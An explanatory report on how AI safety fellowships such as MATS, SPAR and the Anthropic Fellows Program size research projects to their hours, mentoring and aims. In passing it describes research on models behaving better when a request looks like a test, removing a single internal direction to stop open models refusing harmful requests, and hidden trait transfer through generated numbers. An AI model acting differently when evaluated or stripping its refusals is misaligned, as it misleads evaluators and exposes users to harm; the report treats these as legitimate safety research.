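# Scoping research projects to fit fixed-length fellowships and internships

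## What are these programs, and how much time do they give a project?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or goals their developers never intended. Many people enter the field through a fellowship or internship, a fixed-length placement in which a newcomer does research with guidance from someone experienced. Somebody has to find a research question that fits in that time. How big the question can be depends first on the number of working hours, which varies between programs by more than a factor of ten.

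In this report, the *fellow* is the person doing the research, though some programs say scholar, mentee, resident or team member. The *mentor* is the experienced researcher who proposes or approves the project and advises on it, usually for a few hours a week alongside other work. A *stream* is a mentor or group of mentors together with their fellows. The *main program* is the fixed term that every admitted fellow does. An *extension* is a further funded period for fellows who apply and get a place.

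### The programs

The best-documented program is MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. MATS has supported researchers since late 2021 and reported 631 alumni in its call for winter 2027 applicants. Applicants choose among seven tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory or policy, and then among the streams within a track. Fellows work full-time, and MATS covers housing and meals and pays a stipend.

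The MATS program has become longer. It lasted eight weeks in summer 2023, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, and the winter cohort that followed ran for ten weeks, from January 8 to March 15, 2024. MATS's *Autumn 2026* says the main program now lasts ten to twelve weeks. The autumn 2026 cohort ran for ten, from September 28 to December 4, and the next is scheduled for twelve, from January 19 to April 10, 2027. The summer 2027 program is scheduled for June 1 to August 20.

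MATS has also lengthened its extension. In 2024 it ran for sixteen weeks, from April to mid-July. It now lasts six to twelve months and starts about two weeks after the main program ends. MATS accepts roughly four in five extension applicants.

MATS cohorts have also grown, from 63 fellows and about 20 mentors in winter 2023-24 to 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. Its first autumn cohort was in 2026, part of what MATS calls a shift to three fellowships a year.

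SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote, so students and employees can do it alongside other commitments. The spring 2026 round ran from February 16 to May 16, just under thirteen weeks, and listed 137 projects, most of which asked for 5 to 20 hours a week. Mentors and fellows may continue working together afterwards. Kairos, which runs SPAR, reported 6,000 applications for the next round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. That would make SPAR several times the size of a MATS cohort, though each person works far fewer hours.

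Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, originally planned the Anthropic Fellows Program as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, working 40 hours a week and starting in March 2025. The program now lasts four months, and more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025.

At AI Safety Camp, someone with a project idea applies to lead a team, the organizers help improve the plan, and other people then apply to join. The eleventh edition began with an opening weekend on January 10 and 11, 2026, and the organizers scheduled its projects for the fourteen weeks from January 12 to April 19. Leads must put in at least 10 hours a week. AI Safety Camp's *Funding case* budgets for more than 150 people. Leads had to finish revising their plans by October 19, almost three months before the projects began, so a good part of the scoping fell outside the term.

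LASR Labs, in London, runs full-time for thirteen weeks, and its next round is from January 11 to April 9, 2027. Participants assess candidate projects in "week 0" and then write a paper in teams of three or four over the remaining twelve weeks. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship, which now lasts five months. *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists the current cohort's dates as September 2026 to February 2027. The January 2026 cohort had a three-month term with an extension to the end of June, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*.

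AI companies also run placements that are not specific to safety, and these tend to be longer. OpenAI began its residency in April 2022 as a six-month salaried program for people from outside AI. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) describes it as still six months and full-time. Students in Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* work at least four days a week for 12 to 24 weeks. OpenAI (2026) has added a fellowship for safety research, which runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. At the short end, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* lasted eight weeks.

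### Counting the hours

The table counts a full-time week as 40 hours, the figure MATS and Anthropic both give, and a month as four and a third weeks.

| Program | Length | Hours a week | Hours in the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 13 weeks | 5–20 | 65–260 |
| AI Safety Camp (project leads) | 14 weeks | 10 or more | 140 or more |
| MATS, summer 2023 | 8 weeks | 40 | 320 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | 40 | 400 |
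| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | 40 | 480 |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | 40 | 520 |
| Google DeepMind student researchers | 12–24 weeks | 32–40 | 384–960 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | 40 | about 690 |
| Astra | 5 months | 40 | about 870 |
| OpenAI Residency | 6 months | 40 | about 1,040 |

A SPAR fellow at the bottom of the range has 65 hours, which is less than two full-time weeks. The same project description would not suit both that person and an Anthropic fellow with ten times as many hours. Teams complicate the comparison, since three or four LASR participants have between 1,560 and 2,080 hours among them but still only thirteen weeks to use them.

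An extension changes a project's total hours more than anything in the table. A full-time extension of six to twelve months is 1,000 to 2,100 hours, two to five times the hours in the MATS main program.

Fellows spend very little of this time with their mentors. Rocket and colleagues surveyed the winter 2023-24 fellows and found that the median fellow's mentor spent 2.0 hours a week communicating with them, while the mean was 3.0. The median comes to 20 hours over a ten-week term, or one hour for every twenty the fellow works. The gap between median and mean suggests that a minority of fellows got much more. Others got less. One remote fellow described a single weekly meeting of 20 to 30 minutes towards the end, with almost no help on the project between meetings.

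These are fellows' own estimates from a cohort with about three fellows per mentor. The summer 2026 plan had close to one mentor per fellow, so contact may well have risen since. MATS still tells applicants to expect modest contact, at least one hour a week plus messages on Slack. Arrangements vary by stream. At the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, an hour a week is the minimum and two or three hours are not unusual. One biosecurity mentor in the autumn 2026 cohort offered half an hour every Monday and Thursday and told applicants not to expect help with debugging code. In the summer 2026 cohort, a mentor on the theory of trustworthy AI planned an hour alone with each fellow plus a two-hour group meeting.

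SPAR asks mentors for a comparable commitment. They choose from 2 to 10 hours a week, or 26 to 130 over the term, and a mentor with several fellows has to divide that time among them.

Mentors have little spare time to help when a project runs into trouble. In the same MATS survey, 95% of mentors said that time spent on one more fellow would have come at the expense of their own projects. MATS provides some of this help through research managers, staff who check in with fellows weekly about progress and obstacles. The median fellow reported getting 10% more done because of them, and also reported gaining 10 productive hours. These answers are hard to reconcile, because 10% of a 400-hour term is 40 hours. The managers probably do help, but it is unclear how much.

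### What comes out of those hours

Fellows do not spend all 400 hours on their projects. In winter 2023-24, MATS ran a weekly discussion group on AI safety strategy for the first seven weeks, with reading before each session of 1 to 1.5 hours. The median fellow went to four sessions. There were also 12 seminars by guest speakers, five workshops run by staff, weekly sessions of short practice talks, a careers fair and several networking events. Halfway through, every fellow had to hand in a research plan setting out the risk that motivated the work, why the work would help, and the steps of the project. The term closed with a two-day symposium at which each fellow gave a ten-minute talk.

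Fifty of the 63 fellows applied for the extension. MATS considered outside funding when deciding who got it, so many of them were writing grant applications while they were trying to get results.

In the large shared stream that Anthropic researchers lead at MATS, fellows hear project pitches, spend about a week trying some of them out, and begin their assigned project in week two. That first week is probably time well spent, but it leaves nine weeks of a ten-week term for the project.

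Suppose a fellow spends one week choosing a project (40 hours), attends four discussion groups (5), goes to every seminar and workshop at about an hour each (17), spends two days each on writing the research plan and preparing the talk (32), and sits through the symposium (16). That comes to roughly 110 hours and leaves about 290, or a little over seven weeks. The seminar lengths and two-day allowances are assumptions. Skipping every seminar would save less than half a week, since most of the 110 hours go to choosing the project and presenting it, which are hard to skip.

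Some streams make up time by starting early. Neel Nanda, who leads a stream on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model), put his winter 2023-24 candidates through remote training from November 20 to December 22. The last two weeks were a research sprint done in pairs. The pairs he accepted continued their sprint projects in the main program, so they arrived in January with a question and some results. Ten of the 30 people in the training reached the main program.

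### Why a fixed end date changes the planning

A fellowship ends on a fixed date, whereas a doctoral student or staff researcher can usually take longer if the work turns out to be harder than expected. The summer 2025 MATS cohort, for example, ended with a symposium on August 22 that included a poster session for all the fellows' projects, so even fellows whose experiments had overrun had to present a poster. The research question therefore has to be small enough to answer in the time available, and the mentor has to judge its size before anyone knows how hard it is.

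A delay also takes up a larger share of a short program. A week lost to a broken experiment is well under 1% of a three-year doctorate but 10% of a ten-week term, or about 14% if only seven of those weeks are available for the project.

Meetings are also scarce. A fellow who sees the mentor once a week has ten meetings in ten weeks. One falls in the week of trying out projects and another in the week of the symposium, which leaves eight in which the mentor can notice that the work is going wrong and change its direction. Slack messages help, and many mentors promise to reply within a day or two, but a fellow who doesn't realize the work is going wrong won't know to ask.

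Calendar time also matters, because some steps take days however many hours the fellow works. A part-time SPAR fellow loses almost no working time to a training run that lasts a weekend, while a full-time fellow waiting on a run in the middle of the week needs other work to do. This favors the part-time programs a little. However, someone who works on a project for five hours a week has to get back into it each time, so 65 hours spread over thirteen weeks may produce less than 65 hours of full-time work.

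The extension makes the end date more flexible but does not remove it. Rocket and colleagues expected fellows to turn their projects into publications during the extension, so a winter 2023-24 project could reasonably have lasted 26 weeks, ten in the main program and sixteen after it. But a mentor choosing a question in January did not know who would apply for the extension, find funding or be accepted. The safe choice was a project that would be worth having after ten weeks and could still use another sixteen, which left fewer questions to choose from than either length would alone.

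## Is the project meant to produce a paper, a trained researcher or help for the mentor?

A worthwhile ten-week project can produce a paper, teach the fellow to choose and test research questions even if nothing is published, or give the mentor a dataset or tool that speeds up their own research. The best project size differs for each aim. Programs, and mentors within the same program, disagree about which aim comes first.

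### What the programs aim for

Anthropic started with the most specific goal when it announced its pilot, which was for every fellow to finish the six months with a research paper as first or co-first author, the position that normally goes to whoever did most of the work. This goal made no allowance for projects that fail. Anthropic had some reason for optimism because its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, not counting any that stalled, and had published many of them at top venues.

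Anthropic has since loosened the wording. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it asked for a public output, such as a paper submission, and its latest call also gives a paper as one example. The program had meanwhile become two months shorter, so relaxing the goal was probably sensible, because fellows can choose when to submit a paper but can't control when reviewers accept it.

MATS puts training first. It says its aim is to find and train talented people to reduce the risks from AI, and in its winter 2027 call it describes a bottleneck in the supply of researchers. It expects more impact from what fellows do later in their careers than from the research they finish in the term. Training and research output usually go together, because people learn research by doing it, but they sometimes conflict. In summer 2023, some MATS mentors played down research output and encouraged fellows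 to change direction often, so that they would develop better judgment.

MATS calls this judgment research taste. Rocket and colleagues define it as good judgment about which questions to investigate, which hypotheses to consider and how to measure progress. It includes knowing when to stop or change a line of research. By that definition, a fellow who abandons a weak question in week four has practiced a skill that MATS wants to teach, even though someone counting papers would consider the month lost.

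Taste is also hard to teach in ten weeks. The winter 2023-24 fellows rated themselves out of ten at the start and end of the program, and their average rating rose by 1.35 points for taste, 1.53 for technical skill and 1.93 for knowledge of the field. Self-ratings are weak evidence and the differences are small, but the order is plausible. Nanda (2025), in *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, says taste takes a long time to acquire because the feedback is poor. A fellow who works on a single question all term gets one chance to find out whether it was a good choice.

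In its largest track, which covers experiments on AI models, MATS expects projects to produce something concrete by the end of the program, such as a paper, a set of tests for models, an open-source tool or a technical report. It also wants fellows who can explain why their work reduces risk, not only whether it will lead to a publication. Fellows in the stream led by Anthropic researchers usually produce a first or co-first author paper, but they often finish it in the extension, a period of funding and mentoring after the main program. About 60% of fellows' total time at MATS falls in the extension, so a project can aim for a paper without having to fit all the work into ten or twelve weeks.

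Nanda's own stream combines the aims. His fellows work in pairs on an interpretability paper, and each pair gets an hour and a half of his time a week. But he says his main goal is to teach people to do great research and that publishing is a bonus. Some of the teaching happens in the remote training before the main program, where candidates try projects of a few days each ahead of the sprint. Some false starts therefore happen early and take days instead of weeks.

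SPAR offers experience and guidance to fellows, many of whom have never done research. Mentors get help with their projects and a chance to practice managing research. SPAR also tells both groups that the finished work will help them get later opportunities.

AI Safety Camp leans further towards training. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen, one of its organizers, describes it as mainly a place to learn by doing and partly an incubator for new collaborations. Alumni have founded ten organizations. After interviewing participants and mentors, Steiner (2022) estimated in *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* that about 35% of the camp's purpose was finding out whether research suited people, 30% was giving them something to show employers and only 15% was the research itself. The percentages are one person's impressions, but they are a reason not to judge the camp by its papers. Some participants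 decided that the work wasn't for them, which Steiner counts as a success.

### What mentors want

Mentors give up research time to supervise, so it is reasonable for them to want some research in return. In the winter 2023-24 survey, 95% of mentors thought another fellow would set back their own projects. MATS also asked how they would otherwise have spent the winter. For 74%, mentoring took time from projects they were already pursuing outside MATS. The other 26% would have spent some of the time on projects they couldn't get to during the program.

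The four benefits that MATS mentors named most often were helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor, advancing AI safety in general, and "advancing my particular projects." The last of these fell furthest short of expectations. Many fewer mentors said that MATS had advanced their own agenda than had expected it to, while slightly more said that they had helped new researchers than had expected to.

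Rocket and colleagues mostly blame first-time mentors' expectations, which were too high for a ten-week project. This is plausible, since 16 of the 23 mentors they list were new to MATS. The choice of projects may also have played a part, because a question that a newcomer can answer and present in ten weeks may not be the one holding up the mentor's research.

Mentors reported different benefits. One said that a project on interpretability benchmarks was getting done that otherwise wouldn't have been. Another thought the research output mattered less than the mentoring experience, which had put them three to six months ahead as a supervisor. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, said that mentoring an earlier cohort had led to someone being hired to work on her agenda, so much of the help she got came after the term.

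A mentor who wants to hire may care less about the project's result than about seeing how the fellow works. This matters at Anthropic, where more than 35% of past fellows have gone on to full-time jobs. A future employer can learn a lot even from a project that fails, provided it lasts long enough for the fellow to run into difficulties and deal with them.

### Why fellows push for papers

MATS asked fellows at the start and end of each program what obstacles they faced to a successful career in AI safety. At the end of summer 2023, 75% named their publication record, more than at the start, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* by Rocket, Gil and colleagues. In winter 2023-24, fewer fellows named it at the end than at the start, but it was still the most common obstacle, named by over 60%.

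Rocket and colleagues suggest that the winter fellows concentrated more deliberately on publishable projects "instead of pivoting repeatedly or working on unpublishable work." If they are right, the frequent changes of direction that some summer mentors encouraged to develop research taste also kept fellows from earning a credential. MATS staff say this fits what they saw, but the survey is weak evidence for it because the summer and winter programs had different fellows and mentors, and the winter program was two weeks longer. The summer increase may also have come from fellows learning how much employers care about publications, as MATS itself suggested at the time.

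Few fellows could have improved their publication record during the term, because peer review takes months. Nanda notes that many of the 30 or more papers from his stream are too recent to have been through it. Some of the winter fellows who named their publication record as an obstacle may have had a good paper half-written.

Fellows still have good reason to want a paper. A mentor's recommendation works best with people who know the mentor, but anyone can read a paper. One winter fellow said that getting past the résumé screen at research labs was an obstacle. Mentors that winter judged that 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed could get a first-author paper into a top conference within a year, but that only 23 could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab. For many fellows, a paper was the more attainable goal, and it would probably help them get such a job too.

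Fellows whose mentors are hiring need the paper less, because a mentor who has watched someone work for months has better evidence of their ability than a publication list. This may be why a mentor can sincerely tell a fellow not to worry about publishing while the fellow, who has no promise of a job, still worries.

### One project at three sizes

Suppose a fellow wants to know whether language models behave better when a request looks like a safety test. If they do, tests make models seem safer than they are in ordinary use. The fellow has about seven weeks to work on this, because other activities take up the rest of the ten-week term.

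If the aim is training, the project should take about eight working days. For example, the fellow could write a hundred harmful requests, make a second copy of each with a line suggesting that it is part of a test, and count how often one freely available model refuses each version. If the refusal rates are about the same, the fellow writes a page on the result and moves on to another question. Seven weeks is enough for about four such projects, so the fellow gets repeated practice at choosing and dropping questions, with the mentor commenting on the choices, but probably ends up with nothing publishable.

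A paper takes nearly all of the seven weeks to support a single claim, for example that models from several companies refuse more often when a request looks like a test. A skeptical reader will want more than one way of making requests look like tests, and a control, such as an irrelevant line of the same length, to show that extra words alone don't cause refusals. The fellow then has to write up the results. This teaches careful work, but there is little time to change the question after about the third week. That leaves the fellow only one important choice of direction, which the mentor may already have made.

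Suppose the mentor is developing a way to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it suspects it is being tested. The mentor needs 2,000 pairs of requests that differ only in whether they look like tests, and someone has to check them by hand. That might take a fellow three or four weeks. The mentor can use the pairs right away, even if the fellow never publishes about them. But they are much less useful if they arrive after the mentor has moved on, so a project like this should be small and done early.

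The paper and the mentor's dataset are reasonably compatible. A fellow could build the pairs first, then use them in the remaining weeks for a narrower version of the paper, probably with fewer models. Training is harder to combine with either, because it depends on the fellow being free to drop a question, while finishing the paper or the dataset requires sticking with it. A mentor who wants all three should probably decide in advance when the fellow can no longer drop the question.

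The hours available also limit the choice. A SPAR fellow with 65 hours in the whole term could do the eight-day project once or build part of the dataset, but could not produce the paper alone.

### Do papers make projects too safe?

Many people worry that aiming at papers pushes fellows towards small questions with predictable answers. Steiner, discussing AI Safety Camp, thinks a fixed term has this effect even when nobody demands a paper. A short term calls for easier projects, and a fixed one also calls for projects with predictable length and results. That suits work resembling engineering and discourages conceptual work, where people may spend weeks confused before finding out whether an idea is any good. The participants he interviewed said they hadn't been as ambitious as possible and had wanted to produce something they were proud of.

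A fellow who needs a paper can have good reason to choose a safer project than would be best for the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe project has an 80% chance of producing a modest paper, while a risky one has a 20% chance of an important result and an 80% chance of nothing. If the important result is worth ten modest papers, the risky project is worth two modest papers on average and the safe one 0.8. A program with a hundred fellows would do better if they all took the risk. But a fellow who needs one publication to get a job, and has only one term to get it, should choose the safe project, because the fellow bears the consequences of failure and the benefit of success mostly goes to the field.

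It is hard to tell how often this happens. About a third of the final projects in summer 2023 involved testing or demonstrating what models can do, and a fifth tried to work out how models compute their answers. Results come quickly in these areas, so the numbers could be a sign of caution. MATS disagrees. It thinks work that frequently checks ideas against real models is often the most valuable kind, and it also supported several more speculative areas that summer. The mix of topics can't answer the question, because MATS chooses the mentors and the mentors largely determine the topics.

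Programs that push for papers have also produced striking results. Anthropic's fellows trained one model to love owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and found that a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, as long as both started from the same base model. Fellows in Nanda's stream showed that someone could cheaply stop freely available models from refusing harmful requests by removing a single direction from their internal activity, and several leading labs did follow-up work. Programs advertise their best results, so we can't tell from these examples how many fellows chose something safer. But they show that a small experiment can test a surprising idea. The owl experiment is simple to describe, and few people would have predicted its result.

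The usual argument for aiming at papers is that finishing is a skill in itself. To finish a project, a fellow has to rule out other explanations, decide when the evidence is strong enough and write clearly for people who weren't involved. Nanda lists the first two among the things he helps fellows with. Someone who drops four questions in a row gets little practice at any of this. Finished work is also a credential, and the survey answers suggest that most fellows feel they lack one.

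I find this convincing for people doing their first experimental project. It is weaker when the mentor chose the question and designed the experiments, because the paper is then evidence that the fellow can carry out a plan, but little evidence that they could have made one. Steiner similarly notes that closer supervision might produce more research but would make a good result less impressive as a signal, particularly in conceptual work. Another difficulty with theory and conceptual projects is that an unfinished argument may not be worth writing up.

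The answer also depends on the fellow's experience. Nanda has taken fellows who already had several good papers in his field. One more safe paper would do little for them, and a failed project would hurt them less, so they should be the ones to try risky questions. One mentor in the winter survey thought that becoming a good researcher depends partly on the hours worked, including hours on projects that fail.

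The extension reduces but doesn't remove the pressure to choose a safe project. MATS now awards extensions based on the mentor's endorsement and an anonymous review of the work fellows submit during the main program, which in the past has been a research plan or proposal and a poster. A fellow with a risky question therefore needs a persuasive plan and some early evidence by week twelve, but can leave the paper until later.

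## Who picks the question, and how long should picking take?

To win an extension, a fellow must show evidence by the end of the main program, and choosing the question can take up part of that time. In some streams the mentor has already chosen it when the fellow arrives. In others they choose it together, which can take weeks.

### How much does the mentor decide?

Rocket and colleagues reported that mentors at MATS most commonly "shaped" their fellows' research in winter 2023-24, while others assigned topics or offered a list. Shaping usually means that the fellow has an interest or a rough idea and the mentor helps turn it into a workable project. This still seems to be the norm, since MATS told applicants in January 2026 that fellows typically scope their projects with their mentor in the early weeks.

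Some mentors keep more control. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS listed a stream on cybersecurity tests whose mentors set the project's direction and let fellows decide how to carry it out. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems safe even when they can't be trusted, assigns projects unless a fellow pitches something better. One mentor of a stream on monitoring AI systems offers a fixed list of projects, puts fellows in teams of two or three, and warns that "you should not expect to work on your own research idea during MATS." A Google DeepMind mentor in the same track proposes about five projects but will consider a fellow's own if it is well thought out and close to the mentor's interests, according to MATS.

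Megan Kinniment works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. She gives fellows a list of projects, talks through the options with them, and lets them suggest their own, according to MATS's *Megan Kinniment*. One of her example projects is based on the observation that models are bad at judging their own solutions. If that is holding them back, a quick test of their judgment might replace some of METR's much longer tests. Another would work out how to convert the length of the tasks a model can complete into an estimate of how much it speeds up a person's work. She warns that her interests may have changed by the time the fellows arrive.

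Jacob Merizian, of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, will suggest ideas, help a fellow brainstorm, or guide a project the fellow already has in mind. He prefers topics that overlap with his own work, so that he can give useful high-level advice (MATS, *Jacob Merizian*). Lee Sharkey, of the interpretability company Goodfire, accepts a narrower range of projects. He wants them to build on, or at least draw ideas from, stochastic parameter decomposition, a method he and his colleagues developed for splitting a trained neural network into simpler parts that researchers can study. Within that limit, he and the fellow look for a direction they both like. He won't tell anyone what to work on, because in his experience people do good research when they want to work on the question for its own sake (MATS, *Lee Sharkey*).

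Shaping is also common outside experimental work. According to MATS, one mentor in the strategy and forecasting track pitches a few directions and picks a broad area with the fellow, and then they narrow it together to something "sharp and well-defined."

### Why not let the fellow choose?

The main argument for using the mentor's question is that the fellow can draw on the mentor's judgment without taking much of the mentor's time. Research taste is slow to acquire, but Nanda points out that it takes very little time to use. An experienced researcher can often spot within minutes an obvious flaw that the fellow might need two weeks to discover. Running the experiments, by contrast, takes hundreds of hours that the mentor doesn't have. MATS similarly reported for its summer 2026 cohort that Arthur Conmy, who leads a stream on testing interpretability methods, finds it easier to steer a project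 than to teach a fellow from scratch how to work fast.

Merizian's preference follows from the same shortage of time. A mentor who meets a fellow for an hour or two a week can't spend those meetings learning a new subject. On a familiar topic, the mentor already knows which datasets are unreliable and which experiments have failed elsewhere.

Sharkey's argument about motivation supports giving fellows more choice. So does the aim of training, because fellows need practice at choosing questions. A short list is a reasonable compromise, since the mentor removes the hopeless questions and the fellow still has to compare the rest and explain a preference. Lists work less well for fellows who arrive with strong ideas and relevant experience, which is probably why several mentors who offer lists also accept proposals.

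At the Alignment Research Center, mentors and fellows choose a project that fits both the center's goals and the fellow's preferences. Most fellows work on several projects during their stay, so each choice matters less. If one question goes badly, they can move on to another without losing the whole term.

### Choosing before the fellow arrives

SPAR and AI Safety Camp settle the research question earliest. A SPAR mentor submits a project, SPAR advertises it, and fellows apply to that specific project. SPAR looks for projects that fit its three-month, part-time program, and it expects prospective mentors who are junior graduate students or MATS fellows to propose something close to their existing research.

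The resulting projects can be very specific. For spring 2026, SPAR listed one on companies that make DNA to order and whether screening those orders for dangerous sequences is likely to succeed. The fellow was to examine three to five older control systems, such as those for explosives or the ingredients of illegal drugs, so someone who fell behind could stop at three.

Choosing early makes most sense for people with few hours. For a SPAR fellow with 65 hours, a 40-hour week of trying out ideas would use more than 60% of the project.

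AI Safety Camp puts even more work into the plan. People who wanted to lead a project in 2026 had to apply by September 28, 2025. The camp promised everyone who met that deadline at least one call about the proposal and written comments from the organizers and sometimes from former leads. It judged only the revised version, due three weeks later. One test was whether a remote team could do the project in three months, and the organizers suggested that people with very ambitious plans pick a smaller sub-goal for the camp. Team members applied between October 25 and November 16, and leads had until December 21 to choose among them. Projects began on January 12, fifteen weeks after the first deadline, so the preparation took slightly longer than the project.

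A fixed project needs particular skills, so mentors may turn down excellent people who have different ones. SPAR tells applicants that mentors often want specific expertise, such as economics, a certain programming language or experience fine-tuning models. Demand is also very uneven. The most popular project in fall 2025 drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. People who applied to one or two projects had a 13% chance of getting into any of them, compared with 33% for people who applied to six to ten. Applying to more projects probably helps, although the most persistent applicants may also be the best prepared.

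A question can also go out of date. A camp lead's plan was twelve weeks old when the team started work, and by then another group could have published the answer or a new model could have made the experiment less interesting. The fellows who join also get little practice at picking a question, although the camp's leads get a lot. Sharkey's worry about motivation matters less here, because people apply only to projects that interest them.

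### One week or five

Full-time programs usually wait until the term starts to choose projects, then choose quickly. Fellows in MATS's shared experimental stream spend a week trying out pitched projects. In summer 2026, dozens of researchers at Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organizations pitched projects, and fellows could add their own. The researcher who pitched a project became its primary mentor and had the main say over its milestones. Google DeepMind's mentors similarly planned to present a joint list of projects that fellows could adjust.

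LASR Labs also allows one week for choosing projects, its "week 0." LASR says that learning to recognize a promising project often takes years, so it uses the week to teach prioritization as well as to form teams.

Theory streams vary more in how long they take to choose a topic. Abram Demski, who studies when people would be justified in trusting an AI system, aimed to settle each fellow's topic by week two in summer 2026. According to MATS, a London mentor who works on mathematical estimation expects to spend the first few weeks finding projects that suit the fellows. Those weeks delay the research less than it sounds, because reading and discussion are a large part of theoretical work anyway.

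Team Shard, a stream led by the independent researcher Alex Turner and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, explores for much longer. A fellow who was there from January to March 2026 reported that the team spent about five of the twelve weeks running small experiments to rule out bad ideas and find a project they were excited about. He thought most other teams spent zero to two weeks looking at one or two projects before getting to work. This is one person's impression of other streams, but it fits how the mentors describe them.

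The difference is partly due to the kind of work Team Shard wants. Its past results include steering vectors, which change how a model behaves by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Turner and Cloud want more new kinds of methods, and they will support any experimental work that has a clear idea behind it and helps make advanced AI safe, according to MATS's *Team Shard*. A mentor can't list methods that nobody has thought of yet the way they could list five questions about an existing one.

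Long exploration also takes a lot of the mentors' time. In *Team Shard*, Turner and Cloud say that each of the two mentors meets every fellow for about 45 minutes a week, and that the team has lunch together. One former fellow they quote valued being able to "pivot frequently" without much risk. Another says the stream suits people who want to know what progress on a hard problem feels like. Turner and Cloud chose these testimonials to attract applicants, so the quotes are better evidence of what the stream offers than of how often it works.

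The fellow from early 2026 and his teammate had a weekly meeting of just under an hour, where they presented the last week's experiments and planned the next week's. Sometimes he learned there that he had spent a full day on something that could never have worked. The pair explored for five weeks, so they had about five of these meetings before they had to commit to a question. They finished their paper after the main program and submitted it to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and he still planned to add stronger results during the extension. He worked from about nine in the morning until eleven or midnight, with breaks, which other fellows told him was more than average. A fellow who works 40 hours a week should expect to finish less by the end of the term.

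### Nanda's way: explore before the term

Neel Nanda also gives exploration five weeks, but he puts them before the main program and makes them part of the selection. Candidates first spend 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. He invites about 32 of them to a paid online phase. For the first three weeks they work part-time, reading papers, going to talks and doing practice projects that last several days. The last two weeks are a full-time research sprint in pairs, which counts most in choosing the roughly eight people who go on to the twelve-week program.

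When admitted pairs carried their sprint projects into the term in winter 2023-24, Nanda had already seen how each pair worked and whether its question was leading anywhere.

The gap between the sprint and the term grew from 17 days in winter 2023-24 to more than twelve weeks in summer 2026, when the online phase ran from February 2 to March 6 and the main program started on June 1 (Ha, 2025, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*). A sprint question could go out of date in that time, just as an AI Safety Camp plan can. Pairs could use the gap to read and plan, but many presumably had jobs or courses to finish.

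The arrangement takes a lot of time from people who don't get in. If 24 candidates each spend 80 hours on the sprint, they work 1,920 hours in total, half as many as the eight admitted fellows work in the whole term. In winter 2023-24, 24 MATS trainees received $4,800 each, while 15 others took part without a stipend because there wasn't enough money.

Nanda says the median participant rates the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, though these ratings come from people who chose to take part. Participants he doesn't admit can still benefit. In the summer 2025 round, five of them found other MATS mentors through the phase, and he helped eight to ten write papers from their sprints. Conmy also interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take. Nanda warns that some find the competition very stressful and that a full-time job makes it hard to take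 part.

Few mentors could copy this approach. It needs many more good applicants than places, money for people who won't be admitted, and a subject in which a pair can learn something in two weeks. Interpretability suits it because many of the experiments are quick and need little computing power. A project that depends on interviewing officials or waiting for data wouldn't suit it.

### What is left for the work

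The table shows how much of a 40-hour week is left for the project under each choice. It uses the earlier estimate that activities other than choosing the question and working on the project take about 70 hours of a MATS term, and assumes the same total for ten and twelve weeks.

| Exploration during the term | Hours left, 10-week term | Hours left, 12-week term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | 410 |
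| 1 week | 290 | 370 |
| 2 weeks | 250 | 330 |
| 5 weeks | 130 | 210 |

Each member of a pair from Nanda's sprint gets the 410 hours, plus the 80 they have already worked. Five weeks of exploration in a ten-week term leaves 130 hours, a little over three weeks, enough for one or two training projects but probably not a paper.

As a rough guide, suppose a project's value is proportional to the hours spent on it. In a twelve-week term, extending exploration from one week to two is then worthwhile if it leads to a question at least 12% better, while extending it from one week to five requires a question 76% better. This rule underestimates the value of long exploration if the final question grows out of the last few tries, because the code and understanding from them carry over. It can also overestimate that value, because a paper with half its experiments missing is usually worth less than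 half as much as a complete one.

Four more weeks of exploration take 160 hours, about 40% of the 370 available in the main program but only 6% to 11% of the combined hours of the main program and a full-time extension. Long exploration therefore suits fellows who are likely to get an extension and can tolerate having little to show in week six. They still need enough by the end of the term to persuade their mentor and the reviewers, so they can't put off choosing a question indefinitely.

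For a first experimental project with no guaranteed extension, about a week to pick a question seems right, and a second is easy to justify if the first produces nothing promising. Choosing quickly works best when the mentor arrives with good questions, and it suits people who already have the technical skills and want a paper. Choosing before the term is better for part-time fellows, remote teams, and anyone who would rather be given a defined project. People who want to become independent researchers get the most from long exploration, provided the mentor has the hours for it. Deciding whether an early result is good enough to commit to is harder than deciding how many weeks to allow.

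### Has someone else already started?

Other people may already be working on a question that is good and the right size. The Team Shard fellow says he would have gone down two dead ends if he hadn't been at MATS. Both ideas were sound, but he learned from other fellows at dinner that people were already working on them. Similar conversations led to datasets that their creators hadn't published yet.

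A literature search wouldn't have caught either problem. Searching, even with a language model's help, finds only public work, and a research group may run experiments for months before posting anything. The Team Shard pair, for example, settled on their project about five weeks into the term and submitted the paper only after the main program had ended, so a search in the meantime would probably have missed it.

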